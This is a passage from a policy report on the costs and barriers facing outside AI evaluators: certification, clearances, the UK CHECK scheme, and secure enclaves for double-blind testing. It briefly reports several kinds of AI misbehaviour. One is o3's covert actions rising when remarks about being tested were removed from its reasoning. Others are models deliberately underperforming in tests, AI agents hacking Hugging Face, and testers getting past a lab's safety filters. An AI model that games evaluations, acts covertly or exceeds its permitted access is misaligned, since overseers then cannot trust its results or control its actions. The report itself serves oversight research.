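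In the earlier example of Salop's market, ten evaluators each had fixed costs of $400,000 a year. Adding the department's estimate of $35,000 a year to each evaluator's fixed costs would leave nine evaluators, and adding the SBA's upper estimate of about $198,000 would leave eight. The tenth evaluator was only just breaking even, so any extra cost would have removed it. On these assumptions, a certification requirement shrinks the pool but still leaves far more than two or three evaluators.

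Subsidies could prevent some of that loss. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon offer grants that can cover preparation for CMMC, and CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans for small contractors. The department also offers free training and tools through Project Spectrum, which had 21,535 participating companies by July 2025. But money will not solve every problem, and *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that a universities' technology association also asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts.

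### What certification brings in return

Outside assessment can reveal weaknesses that an organisation misses. The Cyber AB says its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government's assessment that followed. Technical staff, it explains, may hesitate to report problems that their managers could see as failures. Rockwell says that contractors used to falsely give themselves perfect scores. Both have a stake in outside assessment, but the inspector general's review of ten research contractors supports their claims.

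Finding more weaknesses does not necessarily prevent attacks. At a cybersecurity conference covered by Harper, Davies said that compliance "doesn't equal security" because an assessment captures only one moment, while threats keep changing. METR's audit did not prevent the break-in of March 2026. Comparing break-ins at certified contractors with those at similar uncertified ones would show more clearly how much protection the spending buys.

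A CMMC certificate is commercially valuable when a contract requires it, because only certified firms can bid. But this mostly shifts work between firms, and it is not evidence that buyers purchase more because they trust certified suppliers.

CMMC's assessors pass the same kind of Level 2 assessment as contractors, but The Cyber AB says they cannot use the result to qualify for defence contracts of their own. They would have to pay for another assessment.

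## Administrative data: security clearances and secure facilities

Only a government can grant a security clearance, and a sponsor must first confirm that the person or firm needs it. A clearance requirement could therefore exclude evaluators regardless of how much money they have. However, there appears to be no public evidence that any frontier lab requires private evaluators to hold a government clearance.

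### What labs ask for, and what governments test

The Frontier Model Forum asks outside assessors for "security readiness", which covers data handling, confidentiality agreements and access controls. Assessors must show that they can handle sensitive access before they receive it. The forum does not list clearances among these conditions.

OpenAI's screening of Transluce's staff is an ordinary background check, which the company can do as quickly as it likes and for people of any nationality. Hurel and colleagues, who propose tying some access to clearance, describe another private scheme, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers and gives approved ones access to models with fewer restrictions. A lab could still require clearances in an unpublished contract.

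Some government testing of AI models involves classified work. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI, the American testing body, has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow classified testing and build on earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, though that total does not show how many were classified.

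A June 2026 executive order gives secret tests a larger role. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that labs can work with the government to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". They can then give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A model qualifies based on its skill at cyberattacks, which officials measure with a classified benchmark, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). An evaluator without a clearance cannot read the benchmark's questions or check the score. But the secrecy applies to the government's own test, so a lab could presumably still give the model to an uncleared evaluator for other work.

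Government testers have had unusually deep access. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes giving them unprotected models, details of its safeguards and live scores from the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found a way past the filters, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic credits the governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, and does not mention clearances. Many of these testers may hold clearances, but a lab could trust them for their skills or their employer instead.

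### A contract needs a clearance, and a clearance needs a contract

The United States has separate clearances for people and for organisations, as JD Supra's *Security Clearance Requirements in Joint Ventures* explains. To apply, a person needs an employer with a facility clearance and a job that involves classified information. For the employer to apply for a facility clearance, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it because the employer needs classified information for particular work.

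An agency has little reason to choose a newcomer that cannot start for months, but until someone chooses the newcomer, it has no sponsor for its clearance. It can work under a cleared contractor that agrees to sponsor it, or find an agency that will sponsor it before awarding the contract. Either way, a contractor or agency must already want to work with the firm. JD Supra reports that some contracting officers insist on a new facility clearance for a joint venture even when all its members have their own.

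The problem would be worse if an AI lab demanded clearances for ordinary, unclassified tests. A government would not grant one merely because a lab wanted extra reassurance. An evaluator with no classified work therefore could not meet the condition even with a donor's money, whereas a defence contractor such as Booz Allen could meet it immediately.

Britain also requires a sponsor. UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting sponsor* requires an organisation that wants to sponsor applications to approach a government department's security authority first. Staff at a contractor with a facility clearance go to their own site's security controller. Either the authority or the controller can refuse. A five-person evaluator with no government customer and no cleared partner has no one to approach for sponsorship.

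The United States normally clears only its own citizens, although it can give a foreign national limited access to particular material. Britain gives more weight to how long an applicant has lived in the country, and normally requires five years for Security Check (SC) clearance and ten for the higher level, Developed Vetting (DV). Employers can be stricter. A job advertisement on IT Jobs Watch, *Penetration Testers (Multiple Roles)*, was open only to "sole British nationals" with SC clearance, which ruled out people with a second citizenship.

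### How long clearances take

The latest American figures for contractors' staff come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. A first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average and a first Secret clearance 197 days. The decision takes longer than the investigation that precedes it, at 126 days versus 97 for Top Secret and 117 versus 59 for Secret.

Official reports also give much shorter times. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret. Those figures cover only the investigation and leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

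The underlying data are poor. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, noticed that the council had changed one quarter's average for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision. Another recruiter's article, *What DCSA Actually Does*, cites a GAO review from December 2025 that found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate. A third of those data were wrong by more than 20%.

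Even so, the wait is long by the standards of AI development. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. Someone who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day of one release would receive it about five releases later, or about four if the true average wait were 20% lower.

People who already have a clearance avoid most of this delay. The council reports that the Department of War takes about two days to accept someone another organisation has vetted. It also estimates that 80% of workers can start after a preliminary decision, though that figure includes many government jobs that involve no secrets. A former intelligence analyst could therefore join a classified AI test within days, while a university machine-learning researcher might wait most of a year. This difference would give evaluators that recruit from government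 a lasting advantage.

Britain aimed for faster clearances, with targets in 2022 of 25 days for SC and 95 for DV, but the government was missing them badly. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that only 7% of DV cases met the target in April 2022, and only 15% of SC cases and lower-level checks met theirs that September.

Ministers say the service has recovered. Jarvis (2025), in *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, told Parliament that the service was meeting all its targets. When asked for average waiting times that month, he referred to the targets again (*Vetting*, 2025). The following April, he declined to disclose the longest wait for a small or medium-sized firm, citing national security (*Defence*, 2026). If the targets are unchanged and Jarvis is right, most people with a sponsor can get SC clearance before a lab's next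 major release. But nobody outside government can check whether small firms wait longer than large ones.

### Who has a secure room

Cleared staff also need an approved place to work. In the United States, the most sensitive intelligence must stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room the government has accredited as secure against eavesdropping and intrusion. An evaluator in a shared office could not use such material there, even if every employee had a clearance.

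Moshe Schwartz of the National Defense Industrial Association told a congressional subcommittee that small firms often cannot afford to build and maintain a SCIF. Federal News Network's *WeWork model for SCIFs could increase small business participation* reports his proposal to let them use partly empty SCIFs or new ones in federal buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* calls access to secure facilities a "major impediment" for small firms and proposes a pilot programme of shared spaces for cleared small businesses and universities.

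H.R. 6326, a bill in Congress, calls for a proposal to recognise shared commercial facilities as valid workplaces for every type of classified work that the defence department authorises, according to the text on Congress Docket. It also calls for a proposal for a central online system to track secure rooms from construction onwards.

With shared facilities, an evaluator that ran one classified test a year could rent a secure room for three weeks and avoid the large fixed cost of building its own. It would still need cleared staff and a sponsor. It is hard to judge how many evaluators this would help, because the evidence comes from a trade association and a group promoting the pilot, and neither reports how many firms gave up because they had no secure room.

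Official audits have concentrated on oversight. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises how contractors handle secrets on an estimated 90% to 95% of classified contracts. In April 2026 GAO criticised DCSA for not continuously consulting the officials who will use its new computer system. Because DCSA supervises so many contracts, a poor system could delay firms of every size.

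DCSA aims to complete 90% of its vetting for facility clearances within 14 days of receiving an application. Meeting that target would remove much of the delay, but the 14 days would start only after a sponsor had nominated the firm.

### CHECK, a British scheme for cleared testers

The closest existing model for cleared AI evaluators is CHECK, run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its member firms do penetration tests for government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure. Cradduck (2025), in *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, writes that public bodies must use the scheme for systems that hold classified data. Other organisations can hire any tester (NCSC, *CHECK penetration testing*), so the clearance rule covers only part of the market.

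NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) and The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* set out what a firm needs:

- a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, a government-backed check of basic computer security, for every system that holds customers' information;
- at least one team leader who is a permanent employee and has a senior professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council;
- a more junior title for each of the other testers;
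- SC clearance for every tester, or a higher clearance if the customer requires it;
- two recent test reports by the proposed team leader.

Membership is free, but the certificate and the titles cost money. A firm that has everything on the list may still have to wait, because the NCSC accepts applications only when it sees a need. Invited firms then have four weeks to apply.

A team leader cannot work for two member firms, so small firms cannot share one. If a firm's only leader resigns, the firm cannot run CHECK tests until it finds a replacement, whereas losing one of ten leaders would have little effect.

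The NCSC does not sponsor every tester's clearance, according to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024). It has offered more help in a sister scheme for firms that respond to cyberattacks, which requires at least one senior employee with DV clearance. On the application form, NCSC (2022) offered to sponsor up to two such clearances per firm, and to admit a firm that met the other requirements while the first was pending. A new firm could therefore join without already having a DV-cleared employee, because the NCSC sponsored the clearance it required. A government that wanted private evaluators for classified AI tests could copy this arrangement.

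CHECK has become more demanding since November 2024, when the NCSC replaced its list of approved exams with the Cyber Security Council's titles, which also assess non-technical skills. CREST, a professional body for security testers, gives the deadlines in *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*: March 2025 for team leaders and March 2026 for other testers. Anyone without a title by their deadline could no longer work in the scheme. Title holders must also pass a technical exam and complete 75 hours of professional development every three years, according to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*.

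It is unclear whether these changes drove firms out. The NCSC's introduction to the scheme does not give the number of members. Matchtech's *Shortage of Security Cleared (SC) candidates caused by a 'perfect storm'* claims that people with SC clearance are scarce, but Matchtech is a recruitment company that makes money by finding them, and its claim covers every occupation. Membership lists from before and after the two deadlines would show how the new titles affected small firms. They would show little about the effect of clearances, because the SC requirement stayed the same.

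CHECK has one advantage over a SOC 2 report as a guide to quality, because the NCSC regularly reviews samples of members' work. But the NCSC warns buyers that it has not assessed any member's ability to analyse specialist technology, such as industrial control systems. The same caution would apply to AI, since a cleared penetration tester may not know how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming in tests.

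### Which evaluators a clearance rule would exclude

A US security requirement would exclude foreign nationals first. The effect would depend on an evaluator's size. Suppose that a test needs six people and that half the staff at each of two evaluators are not US citizens. An evaluator with 200 employees would have 100 to choose from, but one with ten would have only five and could not do the test.

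Academics would face different obstacles. Many universities do not allow classified research on campus, because researchers cannot publish it freely or discuss it with foreign students. A professor who is a US citizen might therefore have to do the work through another employer. Some would refuse because their careers depend on publishing. Researchers at a British university such as Oxford would mostly need a British clearance, not an American one.

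An international team might need clearances from two governments, and then an agreement allowing its members to share what they learned. Allied governments make such agreements for joint projects, but a small non-profit cannot negotiate one itself. Without one, colleagues in London and San Francisco could discuss only the unclassified parts of their evaluation.

Clearances would also affect evaluators' independence. A government can withdraw a clearance, which would end the holder's classified work, so an evaluator might hesitate to criticise the government's own use of AI. Evaluators would depend on the government, as well as the labs, for access.

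The case for a general rule is that a foreign intelligence service might place a spy inside a small evaluator, and a lab has far less information than a government to detect one. Governments also keep vetting people after granting a clearance. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled in a system that checks records continuously, whereas a lab may check an evaluator's staff only once. But a lab can also reduce the risk without excluding anyone because of their nationality, by keeping the model on its own machines and limiting what each evaluator can see.

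### Tests that need classified knowledge

Some tests can't be done without classified information. Governments classify much of what they know about designing nuclear weapons, so an uncleared tester may be unable to tell whether a model's answer to a question about a warhead is correct. Requiring clearances for such tests excludes few people who could otherwise do them.

Most evaluations do not require classified information. Biologists wrote the Virology Capabilities Test without needing access to a government's weapons files, and people who test whether a model deceives its users do not need such access either. A clearance would not improve their questions. Of the four risks that the European Code requires labs to assess, harmful manipulation and loss of control rarely involve classified knowledge, and the other two involve it only in part.

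Secrecy also makes a test harder to trust. If CAISI reported that a model had passed a classified benchmark, outside researchers could not check the questions for errors or repeat the test with better methods. The government could publish a summary of the results, but readers could not verify the details it left out.

Uncleared evaluators could still contribute to a classified test. Getting a model to show its full ability is a skill in itself, which a team can practise on public material. For example, an uncleared team could use published reactor physics to find which instructions and software tools bring out a model's best answers. It could then pass the method to a few cleared specialists, who would use it with the secret questions and mark the results.

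## Technical pilots and shared facilities: cheaper ways to secure access

An evaluator that never holds a lab's secrets has less to protect and less to certify. Engineers have tried to make this possible with secure enclaves, protected hardware that lets two organisations combine private material without showing it to each other. Security could also become cheaper for evaluators if they shared it, or if a lab, a government or a donor paid for it.

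### How an enclave keeps two secrets

Evaluators want to keep their questions secret, but when they test a model through the lab's ordinary interface, the lab receives the questions in readable form. The alternative is for the lab to give the evaluator the model's weights, which the lab wants to keep secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no lab that has handed over unencrypted frontier weights to protect an outsider's benchmark.

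An enclave relies on a chip that has secret numbers built in by its manufacturer. The chip uses these numbers to produce a signature, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check it. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. The cloud company that owns the machine cannot read that memory, and the key disappears when the enclave stops.

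Encryption would not protect the data if the software inside the enclave sent it elsewhere. The chip therefore takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. In a step called attestation, each side checks that the fingerprints match the software it agreed to before sending anything secret.

Trask, Messing and colleagues used PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, to run evaluations this way:

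1. The lab prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. Paying for it brings only one privilege, the power to switch it off.
3. Both sides check the attestation.
4. If their programs have to fit together, each side can share a mock model or test with invented contents for the other to practise on.
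5. Both upload their real material over encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The review is difficult because the code can contain trade secrets too, so each side may black out parts of its code as long as the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list. Hidden code might be allowed to multiply numbers, for example, but not to open a network connection. The evaluator can then approve code it cannot fully read, because that code cannot send the questions out.

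Both sides must still trust the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not to collude against them. They must also trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and to write sound firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by measuring differences in timing or by disturbing the hardware.

The evaluator also has to trust that the lab uploaded the right model. Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but does not by itself show that customers get the same model. The lab has to be sure that the results it allows out of the enclave do not reveal too much about the model.

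### A pilot with a stand-in model

OpenMined first tried using secure enclaves for AI evaluation in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe this was the first practical test of enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chip for an evaluation between two organisations.

Neither side used confidential material. GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud. Each organisation also set up a small group of its own servers and opened its firewall to the other.

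With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The remaining 96% was human work, mainly writing and approving the evaluation. The total excludes the time each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part, which may have been much longer.

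The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave, but not that a lab would trust an enclave with a valuable model. The evaluator could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a lab would want to hide in a real test. Participants found the process too technical and asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the details.

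### The Gemini trial of 2026

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a larger trial, in which Google DeepMind had put one of its own commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded that January, tested the model with unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

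OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the main advance over the 2024 pilot was that both sides had something real to lose. AVERI's questions covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and had never been given to a model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

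The trial required more trust than the design does in theory. Google could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open-source parts without a major engineering effort, so some of the code stayed hidden and could not be checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system. An enclave is supposed to protect an evaluator even from the company that owns the machine, but here that company also owned the model and helped to verify the enclave. A trial on another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would be more convincing.

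Model size is another limit. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family, had been generally available for over a year, and ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The enclave would then also have to protect the connections between chips, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model.

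Computing power is probably not the main expense. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's overhead at under 5%, though that figure comes from earlier measurements by Nvidia. They found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck. This favours evaluators with lawyers and security engineers, unless labs standardise the contracts and let evaluators reuse code that has already passed review.

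### What an enclave would save an evaluator

An enclave does little to reduce security costs for an evaluator that only sends prompts, because such an evaluator never holds the weights. The main benefit is that the evaluator's questions stay secret. The evaluator still has to store the model's answers safely, since some may be dangerous.

The savings could be much larger for white-box work. An evaluator could use the enclave to search a model's activations for signs of deception and take away only the scores, so it would not need an office secure enough to store the weights. Neither pilot tried this.

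Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives examples of what evaluators could do with deeper access. In a project with OpenAI, researchers removed remarks about being tested from the o3 model's written reasoning, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot edit a model's reasoning. Apollo suggests doing such work in isolated, protected environments and leaves the technical details to researchers.

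Enclaves suit planned tests better than open-ended exploration. If every change to a test took another 28 minutes of joint work, 20 changes would take both organisations more than nine hours. Hacking tests that need the live internet are also a poor fit, because an enclave depends on strict limits on what can leave it.

If a lab cannot see evaluators' prompts, it cannot tell whether someone is using a helpful-only model to plan an attack. It might therefore want stricter background checks than it would for an ordinary test.

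Labs may eventually build much of the necessary infrastructure for their own purposes. Irregular and Anthropic have published a white paper on running models in protected hardware to keep weights and customers' data safe. If a lab served its customers this way, it could probably let evaluators use the same system at little extra cost.

### Deeper access from a distance

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe a wider range of ways to give outsiders deep access. They prefer that evaluators work at the lab, but think governments would resist letting foreigners inspect sensitive AI systems unless an international body oversees the visits. In the meantime, they suggest voluntary visits, which OpenAI and Anthropic now allow, and remote access with strong safeguards. One remote option is "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator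 can run any operation on a model but cannot copy its parameters.

They rate threats to remote evaluation on two scales from 1 to 5. One measures the attacker's resources, from hobbyists to well-funded states, and the other how deliberate the act has to be. The examples include:

| Threat | Resources | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accidentally posts an access key in public | 1 | 1 |
| An evaluator stores passwords carelessly | 3 | 2 |
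| Attackers trick an evaluator into revealing a password | 2 | 4 |
| A disgruntled contractor leaks information or sabotages the work | 1 | 5 |
| State-backed hackers steal the weights | 5 | 5 |

Most of these threats involve ordinary mistakes or dishonesty. Protected hardware cannot prevent these, but it can limit the damage. A stolen password that only allows submitting code for approval is much less useful to a thief than one that gives access to a copy of the model.

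Some of the proposed safeguards are far from ready. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell say it is not yet practical for modern language models. They considered enclaves the most promising way to protect the model and the test data, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The Gemini trial largely settles that question for small commercial models, though Google has not published Flash-Lite's size.

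Simpler measures could also help. A lab can limit how fast data leave its system. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, which gives the lab time to notice. The lab can also add statistical noise to results so that nobody can work backwards to individual training examples. An evaluator can compare fingerprints of the model to check that the lab has not swapped it for a safer one.

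The lab or a cloud company would provide most of this technology. The evaluator would mainly spend staff time on confidentiality training and contracts. Tlaie and Farrell also want clear penalties for leaks, as long as the contracts do not weaken whistleblower protections.

### Who pays and who controls the work

The table compares four ways to pay for security, and adds the case in which all labs accept the same certificate.

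| Arrangement | Who bears the fixed cost | Who controls the work | What a newcomer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator certifies itself | The evaluator | The evaluator, on its own machines | Money in advance, months of preparation and a lab's invitation |
| The lab supplies devices and workspace | The lab | The lab controls the machines and can limit the scope | Staff to spare, money for salaries and an invitation |
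| Evaluators share an accredited facility | Its members or a sponsor | The evaluator, within the facility's rules | A fee, vetted staff and a lab that accepts the facility |
| A government or fund pays | Taxpayers or donors | The evaluator, subject to the terms of the grant | A successful application and an invitation |
| All labs accept one certificate | The evaluator, but only once | The evaluator, within the certifier's security rules | Money for one certificate and an invitation |

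An evaluator has the most freedom if it gets its own security certification, because it can keep its notes, reuse its tools and work for several labs. But it has to pay for the certification before it knows whether any lab will give it access.

**Using the lab's equipment** is the cheapest option for a newcomer that has already been invited, as METR's team at Anthropic has found, but the evaluator can do only what the lab allows while there. MINT Research describes a METR investigation of the incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the agents' message board. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

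A lab could pay for an enclave without controlling it or being able to see the evaluator's questions. The lab can see those questions if the evaluator types them on a laptop that it monitors.

A shared facility would spread the fixed cost of security over many evaluators. In the earlier example of Salop's market, ten evaluators each spend $200,000 a year on security and $200,000 on other fixed costs. Suppose a shared facility could replace all their separate security for $500,000 a year. If each evaluator paid a $50,000 annual membership fee, its fixed costs would fall to $250,000 and the market could support 12 evaluators. If the facility instead charged $5,000 per evaluation, each evaluator's fixed costs would fall to $200,000 and the market could support 14. Charging by use helps newcomers more because an evaluator with little work pays little.

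The facility would also be an attractive target, since one break-in could expose several labs' models and every member's tests. Labs might therefore demand stronger security than any member had before. The proposed shared rooms for classified work would have a similar weakness.

Outside funders already support some of the technology. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of $10,943,400 from Open Philanthropy. The same money would cover cybersecurity certification for 18 organisations, based on the Small Business Administration's highest estimate for a defence contractor. Any number of evaluators can use the software, so the grant could be the better investment, but only if labs agree to use the software too.

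Governments can also help develop shared tools. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. This could save each lab and evaluator from designing its own system, though it would not cover an evaluator's staff costs.

AVERI took no payment for the Gemini trial. It refuses cash from frontier labs but accepts free model access from several, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies pay into a common fund, or pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Either arrangement could pay for a small evaluator's security without making it depend on one lab's approval.

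**A certificate accepted by all labs** would remove the cost of meeting several incompatible sets of requirements, but a newcomer would still have to pay for the first certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. A group that only sends prompts could then meet a lighter standard than one that examines a model's internals.

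No such certificate appears to exist yet. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets common operating conditions for evaluators, but it is not a security certificate. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If every lab relied on the same check, a conflict of interest it missed would probably go unnoticed at all of them.

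### Whether shared access has widened participation

*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research group FAR.AI, notes that outside evaluators often have very limited resources and suggests that better infrastructure could give them more access to models and sensitive information. So far, there is little evidence that such infrastructure has led labs to accept organisations they would otherwise have turned away.

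AVERI is the most encouraging case, because it tested a Google model within eight months of its own launch. But AVERI was already well connected. Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI, and AVERI's first major paper had 48 authors from across the field. The other evaluators in the enclave pilots were government institutes. OpenMined and Google do not describe an open call for evaluators, so the pilots cannot show how a lab would treat a capable group without such connections.

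OpenMined's software has also let outsiders study private material held outside frontier labs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes its use in a project on social media recommendation algorithms with the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online. In *Third-Party Evals*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes how outsiders used PySyft to study a language model's training data without seeing the data directly. But EleutherAI chose to take part, and its data were probably less commercially sensitive than a frontier lab's.

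Secure research data centres are a more established example. The US Census Bureau supports a network of them, many at universities, where approved researchers can study confidential records about people and businesses. Officials check the results before researchers can publish them. The centres let academics use data that they could not legally keep on their own computers, and save small teams from having to build a secure room. In that sense they have widened participation, although researchers still need an approved project and a background check, and those at a university with its own centre have had an advantage.

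The Census Bureau supports outside research as part of its public role and has procedures for accepting proposals from people it does not know. A shared centre for AI evaluators would need a similar commitment from the labs. Without it, the centre would mainly provide cheaper space for evaluators the labs had already chosen.
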